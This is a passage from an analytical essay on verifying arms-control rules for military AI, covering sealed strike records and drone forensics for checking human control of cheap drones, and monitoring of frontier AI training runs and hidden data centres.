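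Willing states could also negotiate a treaty by themselves, as they did for landmines after the CCW failed to ban them. Løvold thinks states that want effective rules must now look outside the convention. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* similarly argues that middle powers should keep holding summits on responsible military AI, regardless of how much the United States and China take part.

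South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate, but it warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere because competing forums could deepen divisions. South Korea and India also feared fragmentation, and South Korea stressed including all the major states. This is a serious objection, since a treaty without Russia, Ukraine or the United States would leave out states developing autonomous weapons fastest. Frontline states are also unlikely to join. Five of Russia's neighbours have just left the mine ban, and none of the seven countries that led the push for a protocol borders Russia.

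A treaty among willing states could still be stricter than any text adopted by consensus in 2028. It could ban autonomous weapons that target people and restore the rules on manufacture and transfer, which would bind companies in the member states. Those companies supply parts and software to the armed forces of other countries, so the treaty could have some effect even on countries that refused to sign it.

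## Checking human control through records and wreckage

A rule that people must choose a weapon's targets is hard to check in advance, because the same drone may fly with or without a pilot and its owner can change the software overnight. Investigators can still try to establish what happened in an attack. Under one proposal, armies would keep sealed records showing that a person gave the order. Under another, experts would take apart downed drones. Both methods concern how a weapon was used, so neither requires counting millions of drones.

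### What an army would record

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, call it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want to ban autonomous weapons. Their solution is to make each army show afterwards that its attacks had a human operator and a responsible commander. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes a later version, which would work roughly like this for a drone that fires missiles:

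1. The operator and the commander identify themselves to the control station, perhaps with personal electronic keys.
2. A "black box" in the station records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The record runs from just before the operator selects a target until shortly after the order to attack.
3. Another black box on the drone records the missile launch and its time.
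4. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of each record. "Glass boxes", whose design is public, store the fingerprints and the times.
5. The station sends its fingerprint over the radio link to the glass box on the drone.
6. An international inspectorate collects the fingerprints on visits or over a secure connection. The army keeps the records.
7. Months later, the inspectorate asks for the records of particular attacks and checks them against the fingerprints.

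The order must have come before the launch to have caused it. The station's fingerprint on the drone also shows that the two were in contact at the time.

Inspectors could choose attacks at random or on suspicion. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, and for swarms that split into more groups than the army's available operators could have controlled. He expects a delay of months, but probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer help an enemy in the current fighting. Some details stay sensitive for longer. Russia hunts Ukrainian drone pilots, for example, so Ukraine would want the records to identify them by code.

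### How the fingerprint works

The fingerprint is the output of a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions, always produces 64 characters. It turns the word "hello" into a code that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. Changing a single pixel of a video would alter its code just as thoroughly.

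Anyone who has the file can compute its code almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its code or to make a second file with the same code. An inspectorate can therefore hold the code for an attack's file without learning where the attack took place or what the drone saw. Hackers who stole the whole collection would get only strings of meaningless characters.

The one exception is that someone who can guess a file exactly can confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint. Nobody could guess every pixel of a video, but someone could guess a short entry, such as an operator's identity, so an army should add random data to short entries before computing their fingerprints.

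When the army later hands over a record, the inspectors run the same calculation on it. If the codes match, they can be practically certain that nobody has altered the record since the army sealed it.

### A sealed record can still be false

The fingerprint does not show that the record was true when the army sealed it. An army could let software choose a target and have a soldier press a button, and the video would show a person's hands on the controls. Gubrud and Altmann would require a deliberate action to order the attack, and another to select the target if there was any ambiguity. They would also require the commander to judge the target without relying on machine recognition. The records would help enforce these requirements. If operators regularly approved targets half a second after they appeared, inspectors could see that nobody was exercising much judgement.

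A more determined cheat could feed the black box prerecorded footage. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) uses aviation to explain the weakness. Investigators trust a flight recorder because its manufacturer seals it and somebody other than the airline opens it. A record produced by the operator's own computer is closer to a logbook that the crew writes. The paper proposes adding a secure chip, vouched for by its maker, that reports which software the computer was running. This would make records harder to fake, but rival armies would have to agree on a chip maker, and Russia is unlikely to trust an American company's certificate.

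An army could even more easily leave an attack out of its records. The attack would then have no fingerprint, so inspectors could not find it by sampling fingerprints at random. They would need to learn of it from witnesses, intercepted signals or wreckage, and then ask for the matching record. The scheme can therefore give high confidence that a record is unaltered and moderate confidence that a person ordered the attack it describes. Without outside evidence, it gives little confidence that the army recorded every attack.

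### Putting the scheme on a $500 drone

Altmann considers the added cost negligible next to the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a large, reusable drone like the TB2. For a $500 FPV drone, whether the cost is negligible depends on where the equipment goes. A $200 glass box for the control station would add 40 cents per drone if the crew used it to fly 500 drones. A $25 box on every drone would add 5 percent, or $250 million for 10 million drones a year. The army would also lose each box with its drone, often before an inspector could visit.

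A one-way drone can't keep its own record because it blows itself up. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute both fingerprints. But if a pilot locks on to a truck from 500 metres away, jamming may cut the link immediately, leaving about 22 seconds unrecorded.

The station would still have a record of the pilot choosing the truck. Inspectors could check that choice, but not whether the drone hit that truck or switched to another vehicle. An army that never recorded the data could also blame jamming for the gap. Inspectors might suspect a unit that lost far more data than its neighbours, but it might have faced stronger jammers. Drones with fibre-optic cables suit the scheme much better, because they can usually send video until impact.

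Updates to the drone's software matter less than in an ordinary inspection, since the record concerns a particular attack. An update to the control station is more dangerous because it could falsify the data sent to the black box.

Armed groups and states outside the agreement would keep no such records. A member could still use its own records to answer a false accusation, so it has a reason to keep them even if its enemy doesn't.

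### Two million attacks a month

Ukraine already operates roughly half of this scheme. Its drone units made more than a million verified strikes between January and mid-July 2026, including about 200,000 in June, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). Units earn points that they can exchange for equipment, so they have a strong incentive to submit evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026) explains that the military stores a video of each result in its DELTA combat system and that a fund under the digital ministry verifies it.

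This shows that an army can collect strike videos at very large scale during a war. But because the system rewards results, its videos have to show what a drone hit and not who chose the target. The system also leaves out most failed attacks, which a treaty would have to include. If one attack in ten succeeded, June's 200,000 strikes would mean 2 million attacks.

Suppose each attack produced two minutes of video from each of two cameras, or about 60 megabytes in all. A month's records, covering 2 million attacks, would fill 120 terabytes, which a modest data centre could hold. The fingerprints and times for all those attacks would take up only about 80 megabytes.

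The army could hand over even less by combining the fingerprints in pairs, computing a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeating until only one was left. Changing any of the 2 million records would change that final code. To prove later that a record was among them, the army would supply the record and 21 other fingerprints totaling less than a kilobyte. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies related methods to a prototype that logs the actions of AI agents. It warns that a log is no longer reliable if whoever keeps it is a party to the dispute. The army would therefore have to give the final code to someone else before it had a reason to rewrite the records.

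Inspectors could watch a random sample of the 2 million videos rather than all of them. If 1 percent of the records were visibly suspicious, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would need almost the same sample size even if the army made ten times as many attacks.

Other recent designs are less specific to weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes devices that carry machine-readable legal limits and return a record of their decisions when they reconnect. Its example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. A one-way attack drone never reconnects, so this design would need the same changes as Altmann's. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that tamper-resistant hardware meant for data centres might also verify how drones make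 decisions. A party could stop the verification at any moment, but in the paper's view the arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind.

None of these designs tests the original scheme on a weapon. Altmann himself wrote in 2024 that the scheme still needed development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

### What a wreck can prove

Investigators do not need the owner's permission to examine a wreck. *Sherlock Drone*, by Kallenborn and Plichta, presents drone forensics as a new method for global security. In an essay based on that article, Kallenborn argues that verification should focus on weapons during and after use, because making a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish and what it only suggests.

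| Evidence | What it can establish | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No control receiver in an intact drone | Nobody was steering it by radio | Software chose the target, since the drone may have flown to fixed coordinates |
| AI computer | The drone could run image-recognition software | Autonomy, since navigation and terminal guidance use similar computers |
| No AI computer | The drone could not run demanding image recognition | Human control, since a simple sensor can also trigger an attack |
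| Flight log | Which commands reached the drone, if the log is complete and genuine | How much thought the pilot gave them |
| Very fast reaction | Software was probably steering | Software also chose the target |
| Hundreds of drones at once | They probably did not each have a pilot | Autonomous targeting, since they may have followed preset routes |

Kallenborn treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. That is reasonable for drones that recognise targets by camera, but not for all drones. The Harpy was searching for radars by their signals in the 1990s, long before such chips existed.

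A missing receiver can be much stronger evidence that a wreck was autonomous than an AI computer is. Suppose 5 percent of the wrecks of some model are autonomous and the rest had pilots. All the autonomous ones have an AI computer, but so do 30 percent of the piloted ones. Finding the computer raises the chance that a wreck is autonomous from 5 percent to only 15 percent. If none of the autonomous ones has a receiver, and an explosion has destroyed all trace of the receiver in 1 percent of the piloted ones, finding no receiver raises the chance from 5 percent to 84 percent.

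Wrecked Russian drones have produced conflicting evidence about human control. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia's V2U is probably fully autonomous, partly because Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control. But Ukraine's military intelligence has found a modem for manual control, with a Ukrainian SIM card, in the V2U, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Both could be right, because Russia has changed the design. Litnarovych (2025), in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*, reports that a Shahed also had both an Nvidia AI computer and a modem for manual control from up to 150 km away.

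Forensic evidence can also suggest that a weapon was not autonomous. Ukrainian specialists found that Russia's Orion drone lacked the computing power to run advanced AI on board, and CSIS concluded that it was essentially a piloted aircraft. Specialists who studied footage of a Lancet loitering munition attacking a sea drone thought the Lancet's manoeuvres in the final approach looked more like a human pilot's than software's. That judgement was expert opinion, and nobody has published how often such experts are wrong.

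### How the Zaporizhzhia case came together

The fatal attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows how several weak clues can add up to a strong case. The usual Molniya is a plywood aircraft with a radio link to a pilot. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes a version with only a camera and a computer. Three days before the attack, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said Russia had begun using this version in large numbers around the city (Levytska, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026).

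At first, outsiders had little more than his description and photographs. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had confirmed the type of chip. Investigators then gained access to unencrypted data on the computer. According to Meduza, they found the target list and images of terrain that the drone could use to stay on course.

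The drones' radio silence is also evidence against remote piloting. The group was small enough for each drone to have had a pilot, but a pilot flying by video needs a video signal from the drone. Preset coordinates could also explain the silence, which is why the target list matters so much.

The combined evidence gives fairly high confidence that this version of the Molniya can pick a target by itself. It gives less confidence about the drone that killed people, because the published account did not show that drone's wreckage.

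### Plenty of wreckage, mostly in enemy hands

The explosion in a successful attack destroys much of the evidence, so investigators learn most from drones that fail. Cheap mass produces many such failures. Ukraine's defence ministry reported hitting almost 59,000 Russian drones in August 2026. UNITED24 Media's *A Russian Drone That Takes Off Every Minute Along Ukraine’s Front* puts confirmed Molniya losses alone at up to 24,000 a month.

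If only one in 100 of the August drones left a wreck worth examining, investigators would have 590 wrecks. If 1 percent of those came from autonomous drones, investigators would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. The real odds would be somewhat worse, because the wrecks are not a random sample. Jamming can bring down a piloted drone almost intact, whereas a drone without a radio link has to be shot down or crash on its own.

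An army that expected its drones to be examined could hide the evidence. Kallenborn warns that advanced drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data. A self-destruct device adds weight and cost to a $500 drone, but encryption adds almost none of either. The Zaporizhzhia investigators were lucky that the Russians had not used encryption. The maker could also install an unused receiver, for perhaps $15, to make the drone look piloted. But to fool Ukraine's radio monitors, the drone would have to transmit a video signal, which would make it easier to detect and give up one of the main advantages of flying without a pilot.

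Most wrecks end up with the country under attack, which has a motive to accuse its enemy and could easily remove an antenna so that a drone looks as if no one was controlling it. A neutral team would therefore have to collect some of the drones itself and send parts to more than one laboratory. Chemical weapons inspectors similarly need samples they can trace from the site of an attack.

Unlike the records scheme, forensics works on drones from armed groups and from states that have signed no agreement, though it may not show who launched them. With an intact, unencrypted drone and a reliable account of where it came from, investigators could be highly confident about what that model can do. They could usually be only moderately confident about how it chose its target in a particular attack. They could never show that an army had no autonomous drones, because it might have some that investigators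 had not yet recovered.

### Keeping the processor away from the detonator

Russell suggests building remotely piloted weapons with no connection between their onboard processors and their firing circuits, which would make them harder to convert to autonomous use. Software could fly the drone and recognise a target, but only a signal from a person could fire the weapon. This rule is clear for drones that launch missiles or drop grenades.

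An inspector could check whether a drone needs a human signal to detonate, without reading any code. With the explosive removed, the inspector would trace the wires, run the drone's software and measure whether the software could ever send current to the firing circuit. Inspectors could open a random sample of drones from each factory. The human signal would need a receiver separate from the flight computer. At an assumed price of $15, the receiver would add 3 percent to the cost of a $500 drone.

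The rule works less well for a drone that explodes on impact. Once somebody has armed the fuse, software can set off the warhead by steering the drone into a target, even if no wire connects the software to the warhead.

A treaty could require the pilot to arm the drone near the end of its flight, but that is when jamming is worst. Arming it earlier would leave time for the software to change targets. Even if the arming signal expired after 30 seconds, a drone flying at 80 km/h could travel about 670 metres while armed. This window would allow most attacks with terminal guidance and some that the rule was meant to prevent.

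Although a software update can't add a wire, a soldier can solder one in. If rewiring took ten minutes per drone, four people could convert 1,000 drones in about a week. Needing that much time and trustworthy help might expose a small terrorist group, but the work would be a minor burden for an army. Makers could seal the circuits in resin to slow rewiring, though this would also make repairs harder.

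An inspection could therefore give high confidence about the drone inspected but low confidence about the rest of the force a month later. Wreckage would help, because a forbidden wire is evidence of a violation even when investigators can't decrypt the software. They would still have to rule out that someone had added the wire after the crash.

### Who would build the tools?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that diplomats can't solve these problems without AI researchers. They draw a comparison with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Scientists developed equipment that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted.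 No comparable measurement exists for AI, and methods for interpreting neural networks are not yet good enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

Fujimoto and Benz want governments to agree on which code, data and logs inspectors may see, and want researchers to find ways of checking them without exposing the rest. They acknowledge that this may fail for political reasons, as decades of attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention did. They write mainly about advanced models in military command systems, which are far more complex than the software on an FPV drone.

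Checking human control of cheap drones may require less new science. The cryptography for attack records is already widely used, and Gubrud and Altmann's proposal mostly needs engineers to build it and opponents to try to defeat it. AI researchers could contribute more to forensics. They could film thousands of flights with and without pilots, measure how often experts or software tell them apart, and publish the error rates. They could also develop standard tests for software recovered from wrecks, so that laboratories in different countries reach the same conclusions.

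Governments could try part of the records scheme before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the fingerprints and later confirm that a recording was authentic. Ukraine, for example, could send a neutral state a single daily fingerprint covering all the strike videos in DELTA. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about Ukraine's operations, and if someone later accused Ukraine of an autonomous attack, it could at least prove that it had not altered its video since the day it sent the fingerprint.

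## Limits on training large AI models

A sealed record is easier to keep in a data centre than on a $500 drone that blows itself up when used. Proposals to limit the most advanced AI, known as frontier AI, therefore focus on the data centres where companies train it. During training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and often several months.

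These data centres resemble exquisite systems more than cheap ones. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the largest known one has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip. It has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, the price of 380 F-35A fighters. Only a few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

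### Declaring a training run

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Training runs that used more than an agreed amount of computation on certain chips would be illegal unless the country declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. Both countries could still train stronger models, but neither could surprise the other with one.

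Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly governed secretariat would receive a limited part of these records and compare it with chip inventories and other evidence. If the secretariat found a discrepancy, it could ask for access to the site. The limits would apply to every large training run, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was military or civilian.

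Existing rules are much weaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that they rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Each would help establish whether declared runs were described accurately and followed the rules, whether known data centres did undeclared work, and whether anyone had a hidden data centre.

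| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips log their own activity | A rival may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Suitable taps still need development |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
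| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Other parties can't easily check the findings |

The last three could start soon, but the first three need a good deal of research. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until that research is done.

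*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network tap that uses the same kind of fingerprint as Altmann's scheme for drone attacks. A verifier fingerprints and timestamps all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and the owner must later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The design has the same gap as the drone records, since it can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

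### Why better monitoring may not bring agreement

Daley warns that the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described, between proving compliance and exposing secrets, also applies to AI. The same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a training run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might need to know how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts would reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

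Better technology may not solve this, because better tools for monitoring are also better tools for spying. Even if the secretariat received only a weekly total of chip use, a sudden fall could reveal a power shortage or a failed experiment, especially if a rival combined it with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with more capable AI.

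Daley also warns that governments decide on political grounds how much verification is adequate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither could have been derived from seismic measurements. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

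These problems can make one another worse. A country that fears spying will share less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, and this increases the fear of spying. Daley recommends monitoring tools whose owners can check exactly what they disclose, and joint tests of possible evasions before negotiating positions harden. Such tests took scientists two decades for the nuclear test ban.

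The CFE treaty suggests that states can sometimes escape this cycle. It let inspected states cover equipment and close small rooms, because inspectors only needed to count large weapons. An AI agreement could make similar concessions if it covered only very large training runs. But both countries would first have to want an agreement, and Daley accepts that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to give its rival warning.

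### How small a hidden data centre could be

A higher threshold is easier to verify, because a violator needs more chips to cross it in a reasonable time. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of visibility with a simple calculation of training time. The calculation assumes each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 30 percent of an H100's top speed.

| H100 chips | Power | Visibility without concealment | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
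|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 13 months | 106 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 39 days | 11 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites can usually detect it | 4 days | 13 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very hard to miss | 9 hours | 39 days |

A cluster that looked like part of a hospital could break the agreement in less than six weeks if the training threshold were 10²⁴ operations, but would need more than a decade if it were 10²⁶.

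The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is thin. It comes from a single image-recognition test, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

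A drone factory adds to a force every day, but an AI model may be of little use until its training ends, so inspectors have weeks or months to notice a large training run. Once the run ends, its owner can copy the model quickly. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenges.

### What a drone's vision model needs

An agreement on training frontier AI models would barely limit cheap autonomous munitions. To find a vehicle in a video, a drone needs an object detector, a program that marks and labels objects in each image. The smallest version of YOLO26, a widely available family of civilian detectors, has 2.4 million parameters and uses 5.4 billion operations per image (Sapkota, Cheppally and colleagues, 2025, *YOLO26*).

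Ultralytics' *YOLO26 Training Recipe* makes it possible to estimate how much computation its training took. The developers passed 150 times through a collection called Objects365, which has up to about 2 million images, and then 245 times through COCO, which has about 118,000 training images. Learning from an image takes roughly three times as much computation as analysing it, so the total is about

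(150 × 2,000,000 + 245 × 118,000) × 5.4 billion × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ operations

This estimate is probably too high, because the developers may have used a smaller version of Objects365. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 100 million times as many. Newer models may have used more.

| | Smallest YOLO26 detector | Large general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
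| Operations to train | About 5 × 10¹⁸ | About 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 |
| Training time on one H100 | About 5 hours | About 53,000 years |
| Parameters | 2.4 million | 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020; newer figures are often secret |
| Operations to run | 5.4 billion per image | About 350 billion per word fragment for GPT-3 |
| Hardware to run it | An ordinary processor | Data-centre chips |

Training would take five hours if the small detector kept the chip as busy as a large model would. It probably wouldn't, but even a full day of training on one chip would be impossible to detect from outside.

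Running the detector also takes little computing power. Sapkota and colleagues report 39 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, or about 26 images a second. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) tested this detector and two other small ones on a Jetson Nano, an older and weaker relative of the computers found in Russian drones. All three ran in real time and used about a quarter of the Nano's graphics processor.

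More sophisticated autonomy needs more computing power, but still not a data centre. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) gives the example of Shield AI's V-BAT, a drone that can operate in swarms. Its onboard computer needs to perform 100 trillion operations a second, about 600 times what the detector uses at 30 images a second.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals whose training thresholds range from 10²² operations, above which inspectors would monitor a run, to 10²⁷, above which states would prohibit it. Training the small detector took 1/2,000 of the operations at the lowest threshold. By the same calculation, even the largest YOLO26 model needed less than a fiftieth of 10²². A threshold low enough to catch the small detector would cover work that a student can do on a gaming computer, so inspectors would have to monitor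 millions of machines.

Military practice supports this conclusion. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) write that Ukraine uses vision models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They also describe an image dataset of Chinese origin made to train a detector to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They want governments to regulate military AI based on tests of what it can do instead of how much computation went into it. Such tests could improve export rules, but armies would be reluctant to submit their targeting software for testing.

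### Where large models could help cheap weapons

Large models are more useful in the headquarters that directs the drones. Fujimoto and Benz describe command systems that automatically assign tasks to drones and suggest how to carry out attacks, and they expect military contractors to add frontier models to these systems. A large model could combine reports from many sensors, choose which targets to attack first, and change the plan as drones are lost. It could also help engineers write guidance software, which might shorten the weeks that Ukrainian drone makers need to respond to new jamming.

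According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Israeli forces in Gaza have already used large AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications that helped to identify targets, although such models were often inaccurate in Arabic.

A training limit would restrict only future models. An army could keep using any model it already had, and running a model takes far less computation than training it. Suppose a model the size of GPT-3 wrote 10,000 word fragments of planning for each of the 2 million attacks that Ukraine may make in a month. That would take 7 × 10²¹ operations. Even at a tenth of the speed assumed for training, about 90 H100s could do this within the month, and they would fit in the 12-metre container. A model ten times as large would need about 900 chips, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor.

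Chip security features or network taps might let inspectors check smaller uses, but only on chips they already knew about. A limit on training could still delay abilities that no existing model has, such as reliably directing thousands of drones through a changing battle. Daley's agreement would not delay them. Under it, China would learn that the United States was training a larger model, but not whether the army planned to use it.

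Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computation only for military AI, which would not restrict civilian research. They hypothesize that computing power may be more closely related to danger in military uses than in AI generally, but say researchers still need to test this. The hypothesis is more plausible for strategic planning than for drones, because drone vision takes little computing power. Inspectors would also have to tell military training runs from civilian ones, a problem that Daley's agreement avoids.

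### How quickly capability spreads

Even a limit that worked for the most advanced models might not stay effective for long, because smaller models can soon do what only large ones could do before. Developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation, or adapt an existing model to a particular task. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, an analysis published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, finds that small language models trail the best large ones by "a few months on some benchmarks" and beat them on others. Some openly released large models rank among the best, alongside private ones.

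The cost falls even faster for a developer who can start from someone else's model. The same analysis estimates that a general-purpose model from the Qwen family cost about $410,000 to train. Adapting it to mathematics cost another $25,000. A different developer, Weibo, then spent $7,800 to turn the adapted model into VibeThinker, a small model that matches the previous generation of large commercial models on coding tasks. An agreement that monitored only the largest training runs would miss all three stages.

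Benchmarks may make the delay look shorter than it is. A small model can match a large one on a well-defined test and do worse on unfamiliar problems, which are common in battle. But good performance on a well-defined task may be enough for a drone that only has to recognise a truck.

More efficient training methods also reduce the computation that a dangerous ability requires. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁴ after a little over four years. The container of 100 chips could then reach it in about 13 months. Negotiators could lower the threshold to keep up, but enforcing it would then require finding smaller and smaller data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can prevent violations indefinitely, but they think it could give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences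 before those abilities spread.

That time would be valuable with planning systems that don't exist yet, but it comes too late for the vision models on drones. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes with code and trained models that anyone can download, and no treaty can recall the copies.
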